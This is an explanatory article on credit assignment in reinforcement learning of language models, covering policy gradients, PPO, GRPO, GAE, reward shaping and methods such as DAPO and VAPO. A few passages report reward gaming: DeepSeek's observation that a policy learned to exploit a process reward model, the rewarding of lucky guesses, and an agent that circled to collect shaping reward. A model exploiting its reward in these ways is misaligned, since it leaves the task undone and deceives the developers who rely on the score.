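# Credit assignment and denser learning signals in reinforcement learning of language models

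## How one reward at the end trains thousands of tokens

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a checker or a second model scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to improve language models at mathematics, programming and working with software tools. In many of these tasks, a trustworthy score is available only at the end, when the final answer can be compared with a reference or the program can be tested. This single score is called an *outcome reward* and is often 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or action, is called a *rollout*.

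*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts the length of a rollout at about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for easy mathematics and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Rollouts are longer still for agents, which work with a browser or a code base over many turns. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. *Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding how much each token, step or turn contributed to the outcome. The name goes back to Minsky in 1961, and *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) notes that the behavioural literature called the difficulty the distal reward problem in 1943.

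The simplest method gives every token the same credit. Other methods estimate the chance of success partway through a rollout, either with a trained network or by running the model again from that point. A third group gives extra reward for good steps, good turns or meeting set criteria. Researchers disagree about whether the finer signal is worth the extra resources, and about whether it gives the model new ways to raise its score without doing the task better. All of these methods start from the same simple mathematics.

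### Writing text as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task as states, actions and rewards. For a language model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus every token so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the model itself, which uses its parameters $\theta$ to assign a probability to each possible next token. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) writes the outcome-only case as a reward of zero at every token except the last, which receives the whole score.

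The action completely determines the next state, which is the current text plus the new token. But when an agent works with tools or web pages, the state also includes the environment's reply, which can vary from one run to the next.

The *value* $V(s)$ is the expected final reward when the model continues from state $s$. With a right-or-wrong reward, this is the chance of success from that point. The *action-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected final reward if the model takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues as usual.

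### The policy gradient and its baseline

The model cannot learn by differentiating the checker, which may be a string comparison or a test suite. The *policy gradient* avoids the need. For a rollout of $T$ tokens with outcome reward $R$, the estimate is

$$\hat g = R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning* describes each term in the sum as the direction in parameter space that makes that token more likely. The reward multiplies the whole sum, so a correct rollout makes all of its tokens more likely, including those in detours, while an incorrect rollout with reward 0 changes nothing. On average, this update equals the gradient of the expected reward.

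Averaging out the noise in the gradient estimate can take many rollouts. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) bounds this noise for rewards between 0 and 1. If the expected squared length of each token's gradient term is at most $C$, the variance of the estimate from one rollout of $T$ tokens is at most $C \times T$. This is because multiplying the sum of these terms by the reward cannot make it larger, and the cross-terms between different tokens average to zero, which leaves $T$ contributions of at most $C$ each. This is an upper bound, and the variance in real runs may be well below it, but it shows how noise can grow with length while the reward remains a single number. Averaging over a batch of $B$ independent rollouts divides the variance by $B$.

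A cheaper remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ from the reward. This leaves the average update unchanged, for a reason that takes one line. At any state the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The baseline may depend on anything that came before the token, but not on the token itself.

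In a simple example, subtracting a baseline from the reward removes the noise in the update without changing its average. Suppose a model chooses between two words with equal probability, and the right word earns 1 and the wrong word 0. Let $\theta$ be the right word's raw score minus the wrong word's, so that the gradient term is +0.5 for the right word and −0.5 for the wrong one. Without a baseline, the update is 0.5 half of the time and 0 the other half, with an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, the update is always 0.25, because the right word gives 0.5 × 0.5 and the wrong word gives −0.5 × −0.5.

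The natural baseline is the value of the current state. Subtracting it from the action-value gives the *advantage*,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same point. Weighting each token by its advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible, according to Schulman and colleagues in the 2015 paper. Nobody knows the true advantage, though, and most of the methods in this field are ways of estimating it.

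### PPO and the size of the step

Generating rollouts is expensive, so developers like to take several updates from one batch. The plain policy gradient handles this badly: after the first update the model has changed and the data no longer come from it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to limit the damage. PPO compares the new and old probability of each token through the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ and maximises

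$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right],$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the incentive to raise its probability disappears once the ratio passes 1.2. For a token with a negative advantage, the incentive to lower it disappears below 0.8. The minimum keeps the unclipped term in force when the ratio has moved the wrong way, so later updates can still correct the mistake.

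The clipped version with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. The same objective without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39, worse than random. The clip only limits how far one batch can move the model, so credit assignment still depends on the advantage estimate $\hat A_t$.

### GRPO and the group average

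PPO normally estimates advantages with a *value model*, or critic, a second network that predicts the expected final reward from a partial rollout. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives two reasons to drop it. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it needs comparable memory and computation, and it must learn to predict accurately at every token even though usually only the last token receives a score.

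GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts from the same prompt and lets them serve as each other's baseline. Rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

at every token $t$, where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. These advantages go into PPO's clipped objective, which GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group. GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

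If four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, so the success differs from it by +0.75 and each failure by −0.25. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation gives the advantages. If the variance is computed by dividing by four, the standard deviation is 0.433 and the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. If it is computed by dividing by three, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1.5 and −0.5. *DeepSeekMath* doesn't specify which to use, and the choice affects only the scale. Dr. GRPO, a variant, uses +0.75 and −0.25 directly because, as Wei and colleagues explain, dividing by the standard deviation gives prompts different weights according to how much their rewards vary.

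The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, which breaks the rule for baselines but does little harm. Without the division, including it multiplies each advantage by $(G-1)/G$, here three quarters, and doesn't change the direction of the average update.

A more serious problem arises when every rollout in a group gets the same reward. If all four rollouts fail, or all four succeed, every difference from the mean is zero and so is every advantage. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The drift penalty may still move the model a little, but the reward contributes no gradient, so the model learns nothing about the task from those rollouts. With right-or-wrong rewards, this happens often when a problem is very easy or very hard for the model. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time produces identical rewards in about 66% of groups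 of four and about 19% of groups of sixteen. At a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of sixteen have identical rewards.

The original GRPO experiment scored responses with a trained reward model rather than a right-or-wrong check, so it did not face the problem in this form. With 64 rollouts per question, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems.

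### A failed solution in four steps

GRPO's formula gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it can't reflect differences between steps. Suppose a four-step solution ends in a wrong answer. The model's chance of solving the problem is 0.5 before the first step, then 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0 after each of the four steps. The first step helped, the second was harmless, the third contained the decisive error, and the fourth removed the small chance that remained.

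Uniform credit subtracts the average at the start, 0.5, from the outcome, 0, and gives every step −0.5, so the good idea gets the same penalty as the error. The *step advantage* is the change each step made to the chance of success: +0.1, 0, −0.5 and −0.1. These sum to −0.5, the amount uniform credit gave each step, because the intermediate chances cancel and only the last minus the first remains.

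Uniform credit is still right on average. Of all the rollouts that begin with this first step, 60% succeed and receive +0.5, and 40% fail and receive −0.5. The mean is +0.1, which equals the step's advantage. For later steps, the mean also includes a constant offset, which cancels as any baseline does. The argument for finer credit is therefore that it reduces noise. With correct step advantages, the algorithm can learn from one failed rollout what it could learn from uniform credit only over many rollouts.

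The chances in the example are given. In practice a value model has to supply them, and it makes errors. *Generalized Advantage Estimation* (GAE), from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, controls how far the algorithm relies on its predictions. It starts from the change in predicted value at each step, plus any reward received there:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

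The discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards when it is below 1, but it is 1 in everything that follows. The parameter $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate includes only the immediate change, so it uses the value model's next prediction in place of the actual final reward, which is called *bootstrapping*. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the estimate becomes the actual final reward minus $V(s_t)$.

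| Step | Chance of success | Uniform credit | GAE, λ = 0 | GAE, λ = 0.5 | GAE, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 → 0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.04 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 → 0.6 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 → 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.55 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 → 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The column for $\lambda = 0$ looks best here because the value estimates are correct. If the value model instead overrated the first step and predicted 0.9 after it, the advantages at $\lambda = 0$ would be +0.4 for that step and −0.3 for the harmless second step. At $\lambda = 1$, they would be −0.5, as before, and −0.9. Advantages at $\lambda = 1$ are noisier, but an error in $V(s_t)$ only shifts a baseline, so the average update stays correct.

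Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance, because more samples reduce variance, whereas a biased estimate can lead to a poor policy however many samples one collects. Values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 balance bias against variance, and the balance depends on the length of the response. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the actual reward has a weight of only about 0.6% in the estimate for a token a hundred tokens before the end, which is why some implementations raise $\lambda$ for longer rollouts.

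### Moving the reward and adding to it

At $\lambda = 0$, the faulty value model in the last example produced credits of +0.4, −0.3, −0.5 and −0.1, which still sum to −0.5. Its errors moved credit between steps without making the failed rollout count as a success. A method *redistributes* the outcome reward if the credits in each rollout sum to its outcome reward minus a constant shared by all rollouts from the same prompt.

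Suppose a judge model reads the same solution and gives 0.2 for every step that looks sound. If it approves three of the four steps, the failed solution receives 0.6. Because the judge adds a new reward, a failed solution with ten approved steps receives 2.0, more than the 1.6 for a correct solution with three approved steps and an outcome reward of 1. Zhang's survey makes a similar distinction between 56 core methods, which change how a signal derived from the outcome reaches the actions, and 13 neighbouring ones, such as reward shaping, which supply a related signal without estimating responsibility for the outcome.

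Reward redistribution is older than language models. Temporal-difference learning, the source of $\delta_t$, trains each value prediction towards the reward just received plus the next prediction. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to predict the final return from the whole sequence, then rewarded each action by the change it caused in that prediction. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) instead started from later states or returns and worked out which earlier actions had made them more likely.

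Extra reward can also be safe, under a precise condition. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *reward shaping*, the practice of adding training rewards to guide a learner. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number, a *potential*, to each state. If the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ has the form

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

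then every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is optimal without it, and the reverse. With $\gamma = 1$ the potential must also be zero at the end of the task. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient, in the sense that any other form of extra reward can make a worse policy look optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the danger with a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Basing the extra reward on a potential removes the incentive to circle, because the agent loses on the way back whatever it gained by approaching the goal.

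For text with $\gamma = 1$, the proof uses the same cancellation as the four-step example. The extra rewards over a rollout sum to $\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$. $\Phi(\text{end})$ is zero and $\Phi(\text{start})$ is the same for every rollout from the prompt, so the extra rewards cannot change the ranking of policies. If the potential is the chance of success, the failed solution receives +0.1, 0, −0.5 and −0.1 as before. A successful solution with a 0.9 chance of success before its last step receives 1 + 0 − 0.9 = +0.1 for that step.

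Training can therefore use a score for how promising a partial solution looks in two ways. One is to add the full score to the reward at every step, which can change which policy is best. The other is to add only the change in the score from one step to the next, with the score set to zero at the end. This leaves the best policy unchanged even when the score is a poor estimate.

If each token's credit includes all the shaped reward that follows it, the potentials cancel down to $-\Phi(s_t)$ and shaping amounts to a baseline. Shaping sharpens credit only when the algorithm gives less weight to later rewards, as GAE does with $\lambda$ below 1. Schulman and colleagues show that GAE is potential-based shaping with $V$ as the potential and an extra discount of $\lambda$. That discount brings back the bias from an inaccurate value model, so training may no longer lead to the best policy under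 the reward, even though shaping leaves that policy unchanged.

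## The case for giving every token the same credit

Uniform credit is right on average but noisy. Its defenders argue that large-scale training averages out the noise, and that the tools for finer credit create more problems than they solve. Their main evidence is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model, and a version of the paper appeared in *Nature* later that year.

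DeepSeek started from a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and trained it with GRPO on 16 rollouts per question. The model received reward only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, even though nothing scored the reasoning itself.

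The reward may have strengthened these habits rather than created them. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the same base model 500 mathematics questions before any reinforcement learning and found that it already stopped to question its own solutions. The starting model also matters, because an outcome reward can reinforce only the correct solutions that a model already finds some of the time. DeepSeek first tried two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME.

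### DeepSeek's objections to step scores and value models

DeepSeek also tried a *process reward model* (PRM), which scores the intermediate steps of a rollout, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning it. First, it is unclear what counts as a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, the policy learns to exploit the PRM, which developers must then retrain. DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and it warns that its failure does not prove the approach unworkable. The paper gives no figures for the attempt, so outsiders cannot tell how close it came to working.

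These arguments assume that the task has a checkable answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that step scores are unnecessary in mathematics and programming because answers can be checked, but that outcome rewards alone may not be enough for creative writing.

DeepSeek repeats the objections to value models from *DeepSeekMath* and adds one about long reasoning. A reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial response reveals little about the final reward. A value model can still be correct when the outcome is uncertain. If half of the rollouts from some point succeed, the correct prediction is 0.5, but it is hard to learn how likely each partial solution is to succeed.

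DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on the MATH benchmark, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with GAE's λ at the usual default of 0.95, but came close with λ at 1. At λ = 1 the value model serves only as a baseline, so PPO did best when the value model had the least influence on how credit was divided. This fits DeepSeek's view that value predictions are unreliable on long reasoning, though the comparison covers only one model and one way of training the value model.

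In PPO, each token's reward also usually includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model. DeepSeek points out that these penalties add up over a rollout and may discourage long responses. GRPO avoids this by putting the penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

### How irrelevant tokens average out

Uniform credit rewards or punishes every token in a long solution, though most of them probably make little difference to the answer. This does no lasting harm, because when the choice of token has no effect on the outcome, the expected reward is the same for every possible token and cancels out of the average update, just as a baseline does. A single rollout still raises or lowers the token's probability, but these changes cancel over many rollouts.

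The same averaging recovers the credit for steps that do matter, as it did for the first step of the four-step example. The table shows the calculation for all four steps, using many rollouts that share the first step, many that share the first two, and so on. Each success again receives +0.5 and each failure −0.5.

| Shared opening | Success rate | Mean uniform credit | Change from the row above | Standard error with 100 rollouts |
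|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | | 0.05 |
| Step 1 | 60% | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.049 |
| Steps 1–2 | 60% | +0.1 | 0 | 0.049 |
| Steps 1–3 | 10% | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.03 |
| Steps 1–4 | 0% | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |

The changes from row to row equal the step advantages, and no value model had to estimate them. The harmless second step averages +0.1, as does any equally good alternative at that point, so training favours neither.

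As the last column shows, about 100 rollouts must share the first step before its mean credit of +0.1 is twice the standard error, whereas the decisive error in the third step can be detected after a handful. The number of rollouts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a step that changes the chance of success by 0.01 needs about 10,000.

Long rollouts almost never share their exact text, but the averaging still works because similar situations in different rollouts, and in different problems, involve the same parameters. The averaging therefore needs many rollouts. DeepSeek used about 5.3 million, from 10,400 updates with 512 rollouts each.

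### Wrong turns that end in a right answer

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, went further in its report *Kimi k1.5* (2025), arguing that even a perfect value model could be the wrong choice. The company trained a reasoning model without a value model, using the mean reward of several rollouts of the same problem as the baseline. The model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024.

If a language model takes a mistaken step partway through a solution when it could have taken a correct one, a perfect value model would give that step a negative advantage. But if the language model then corrects the error and reaches the right answer, rewarding the whole rollout lets it learn this pattern of trial and error, which Moonshot considers extremely valuable for long reasoning.

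Uniform credit penalises a mistake as much on average as step-by-step credit does, even though it rewards the mistake in rollouts that recover. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time, and a mistaken first step lowers its chance to 30%. In a rollout where it recovers, step-by-step credit from an accurate value model gives −0.3 to the mistake and +0.7 to the recovery, while uniform credit gives +0.4 to both. But of all the rollouts that begin with the mistake, 30% receive +0.4 and 70% receive −0.6, so uniform credit also gives the mistake −0.3 on average. Step-by-step credit still rewards the recovery more strongly in the rollout where it happens.

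The argument therefore also has to assume that practising recovery helps on later problems in a way the training reward does not measure. Moonshot says its main goal is good problem-solving strategies rather than accuracy on the training problems. But it offers the point as a hypothesis, and the success of a model trained without a critic doesn't test it.

Rewarding whole rollouts also rewards lucky guesses. To limit this, Moonshot left out multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions, and removed any general question that a model could guess within eight attempts without reasoning. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically, but kept 22,000 multiple-choice science questions.

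### Improving GRPO without finer credit

Other teams at first struggled to match DeepSeek's results. Researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong trained Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available base model, with plain GRPO and reached 30% on AIME 2024, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's own run on the same model. They then added changes one at a time, and report in *DAPO* (2025) that with all of them the model reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek used.

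| Change, in the order added | How it works | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30% |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores rollouts that hit the length limit | 36% |
| Clip-Higher | Raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, so that rare tokens can gain probability faster | 38% |
| Soft overlong punishment | Subtracts a penalty that grows near the length limit | 41% |
| Token-level loss | Weights all tokens in a group equally | 42% |
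| Dynamic sampling | Replaces groups in which every rollout gets the same reward | 50% |

None of these changes separates good steps from bad ones within a rollout. The length penalty is an added reward, but it too applies to the whole rollout.

The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came with dynamic sampling. Groups with identical rewards contribute no gradient, and as the model improved, more prompts produced 16 correct answers out of 16, so the effective batch shrank and the updates became noisier. Dynamic sampling keeps generating rollouts until the batch contains only groups with both successes and failures. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, this means generating almost seven groups of 16 on average for each one it keeps. DAPO argues that the extra sampling need not slow training, because the slowest rollouts usually determine how long generation takes, and reports that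 its runs reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling.

The eight-point gain came from adding dynamic sampling to the earlier changes, so it can't be credited to dynamic sampling alone, and later work casts doubt on how general it is. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight responses required substantially more computation without improving accuracy. The paper attributes this to the filter, which it says can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave the bad ones. But DAPO drops whole groups, so the experiment may have tested a different method.

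*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises a clearer problem with DAPO, which tends to discard hard prompts because they are the most likely to produce only failures. Training then concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. Moonshot instead favored hard problems by sampling each one in proportion to its failure rate.

Liu and colleagues improved GRPO by removing two divisions from its formula, and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". One of these divided by the length of each response. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.5, each token in a 100-token answer gets a weight of −0.005, while each token in a 1,000-token answer gets only −0.0005. Because the formula penalizes the tokens of long wrong answers less, training can lead the model to produce more such answers. This bias may explain some of the growth in response length that people had interpreted as deeper reasoning.

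The other division is by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It gives a group with one success in 16 about twice the weight of a group with eight, for no reason related to the training goal. Removing both divisions stopped the model's wrong answers from getting longer and longer. Trained this way for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, up from 16.7% with the same prompt format. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 43.3% means 13 correct answers.

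Current models score far higher on such tests, but these experiments from early 2025 still show that a poor result with plain GRPO may have causes other than coarse credit. A fair test of finer credit has to compare it with a version of GRPO that includes the fixes.

### Which developers use uniform credit

By March 2025, DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance had all published methods that combine a group baseline with a reward for the whole rollout. According to Wei and colleagues, the open-source community largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1. In April 2026, *Bringing Value Models Back* still reported that developers often avoid learned value models because conventional ones are hard to train reliably.

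Some researchers have gone back to critics. VAPO, which came out a month after DAPO and shares members of its team, trains a value model and reported strong results against critic-free training. SAO, a 2026 method for agents, also trains one. We can't tell from these papers which methods companies use in their current products. A developer that reports its method for one model may use a different one for the next, and the DAPO team complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had both withheld key details of their training.

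The popularity of group baselines is also weak evidence about credit assignment. Wei and colleagues list the reasons developers gave for dropping critics: lower memory use, simpler code and unreliable value estimates. Only the last concerns the quality of the credit. DeepSeek itself accepts that a well-tuned PPO can perform comparably, and recommends GRPO as the more practical choice when resources are limited. The wide use of group baselines shows that uniform credit is good enough to train strong reasoning models with acceptable resources, but not whether better credit would have produced stronger models or needed fewer rollouts.

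### Long tasks with few rollouts

DeepSeek acknowledges that its method helped much less with software engineering than with math. On AIME 2024, a math competition, *DeepSeek-R1* reports 79.8% for the finished model, against 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model built on the same base. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source projects, the score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek says it could not apply reinforcement learning to software engineering on a large scale because testing each attempt takes too long. It does not blame uniform credit, but slow testing means fewer rollouts, and uniform credit relies on having many.

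Long tasks also make each rollout harder to learn from. Zhang notes that one wrong tool call in the third turn causes dozens of correct actions after it to receive the same penalty. If a typical turn changes the chance of success only slightly, thousands of comparable rollouts are needed to see its effect clearly.

Wei and colleagues compared GRPO, which gives every token in a rollout the same credit, with PPO using a value model. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent that works in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns. PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points at batch sizes of 128 and 512 rollouts, but the two were level at 2,048. The result comes from one training run per setting, but it matches the arithmetic in that uniform credit caught up once the batch was large enough. Generating rollouts already took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time in these experiments.

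## The case for a learned value model

Uniform credit needs many rollouts because only averaging reveals which steps helped. An accurate value model could give each step its own credit from a single rollout, as in the four-step example. But ordinary PPO, which relies on a value model, failed badly on long reasoning. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, blamed the way developers trained the value model rather than the idea of having one. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.)

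### Why ordinary PPO collapsed

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics. With PPO's usual settings, accuracy fell from the start of training and responses became much shorter. The model scored 5.6% on AIME problems.

The checker scored only the final answer and did not reward short responses, so the researchers examined the advantages. Developers commonly start the value model as a copy of a reward model, since both take a text as input and output a single number. But a reward model is trained to score finished responses, and it tends to give unfinished text a low score that rises as the text nears completion. A value model's prediction shouldn't rise just because the text is longer.

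GAE credits tokens for the rise as if they had improved the chance of success. Suppose the true chance of success stays at 0.5 over a stretch of text, while the copied model's prediction climbs from 0.2 to 0.4. At λ = 0, the tokens in that stretch receive a total credit of +0.2, whether or not the answer is right. Yuan and colleagues found that the earlier a token came, the more its advantage was overestimated. Training therefore favoured the opening of a response over its continuation, and the model learned to stop early.

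The usual λ of 0.95 also kept training from correcting the value model. PPO normally uses the same λ for the policy's advantages and for the value model's training targets, so the final reward's weight in those targets also shrinks with distance from the end of the response. It is about 0.006 at 100 tokens before the end and about 5 × 10⁻²³ at 1,000. The value model therefore learned its predictions for early tokens almost entirely from its own predictions for later tokens, which were wrong at the start of training.

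### Training the critic on real outcomes

The researchers made two fixes and called the resulting method VC-PPO. The first was *value pretraining*. Before reinforcement learning began, they held the policy fixed, sampled responses from it and trained the value model to predict the actual final reward at every token. In one comparison, accuracy on AIME was highest after 100 steps of pretraining, at 30.1%, compared with 20.6% after 50 steps and 25.1% after 150. The paper attributes the decline after 100 steps to overfitting.

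They also gave the critic and the policy separate values of λ, a change called *decoupled GAE*. The critic uses λ = 1, so it always learns from real outcomes. The policy can use a lower λ to reduce noise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a critic tolerates noisy targets better than a policy tolerates noisy advantages. With the critic at λ = 1 and responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, they varied the policy's λ:

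| λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

GRPO reached 35.8% under the same limit. At λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, PPO did worse than GRPO. PPO beat GRPO only when the policy's advantages also used the critic's later predictions. DeepSeek, by contrast, had found that PPO did best at λ = 1. Both results make sense if bootstrapping helps when the critic is accurate and hurts when it isn't, although neither experiment tests this directly.

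With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024, against 38.9% for GRPO. The lead did not extend to other subjects. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 49.4%, and the two were almost level on programming contests. Most of the training data was mathematical.

### VAPO and its ablations

A month later, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, combined these repairs with several changes from DAPO and a λ that depends on the length of the response. GAE's weights on successive prediction changes add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which measures how many tokens ahead the estimate looks. VAPO makes this distance a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the response length $l$:

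$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha l, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

With α = 0.05, a 1,000-token response gets λ = 0.98 and a 10,000-token response gets λ = 0.998. The estimates extend about 50 and 500 tokens ahead, respectively.

Even so, very little of the real reward reaches the start of the response. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) shows that the reward's weight in the first token's advantage is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at any response length. For VAPO, this is about two parts in a billion. The weight is only 14% even one tenth of the way back from the end, so credit for most of the response comes from the critic's predictions. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* uses α = 0.4, and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduced SAO, uses α = 1.5.

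| Setting | λ for 10,000 tokens | Weight of the final reward at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | effectively 0 |
| VAPO, α = 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.0000002% |
| Qi and colleagues, α = 0.4 | 0.99975 | 8% |
| SAO, α = 1.5 | 0.99993 | 51% |
| No bootstrapping | 1 | 100% |

VAPO scored 60% on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B, against 50% for DAPO on the same base model. It matched DAPO's score with 60% of the training steps, and three separate runs peaked at 60% to 61%. The researchers then removed each of the seven changes from the full method, one at a time.

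| Version | AIME 2024 | What the missing change does |
|---|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60% | |
| Without value pretraining | 11% | Credit: gives the critic a sound start |
| Without decoupled GAE | 33% | Credit: trains the critic on real outcomes |
| Without length-adaptive GAE | 45% | Credit: adjusts λ to the response length |
| Without Clip-Higher | 46% | Lets rare tokens gain probability faster |
| Without token-level loss | 53% | Weights all tokens in a batch equally |
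| Without imitation of correct answers | 54% | Adds a direct push towards every token of a correct response |
| Without group sampling | 55% | Draws 16 responses from each of 512 prompts instead of one from each of 8,192 |
| DAPO | 50% | |
| Ordinary PPO | 5% | |

Removing any of the three credit changes left VAPO scoring below DAPO, which has no critic. This shows that a poorly trained critic is worse than none. The comparison doesn't measure how much a good critic adds, because no version keeps VAPO's other changes and replaces the critic with a group average.

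Comparing VAPO with DAPO gives a rough idea of how much the critic contributes. DAPO already includes Clip-Higher, the token-level loss and group sampling, but it doesn't imitate correct answers. Without imitation, VAPO scores 54%, four points more than DAPO, or little more than one AIME problem. Even that lead can't be credited to the critic with confidence, because DAPO also has dynamic sampling and a length penalty, which aren't in VAPO's list of changes.

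Open-Reasoner-Zero, another project from early 2025, also used PPO with a value model but avoided bootstrapping by learning from the final reward. According to *VAPO*, it performed only about as well as GRPO and DAPO. This is consistent with VC-PPO, where a critic used only as a baseline did no better than the group average.

### Theoretical objections

Yuan and colleagues claimed to show mathematically that the policy can use any value function without additional bias. But Qi and colleagues point out that an imperfect critic biases the advantage whenever λ is below 1. With such a critic, the claim therefore holds only at λ = 1, so it does not cover VAPO, which uses the same separation but bootstraps heavily.

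If the critic's predictions were perfect, any λ would give the right average update, so VAPO's α is a judgement about how far to trust the critic, not a value derived from theory. Training the critic on real outcomes corrects its recurring errors, provided the critic keeps up as the policy changes.

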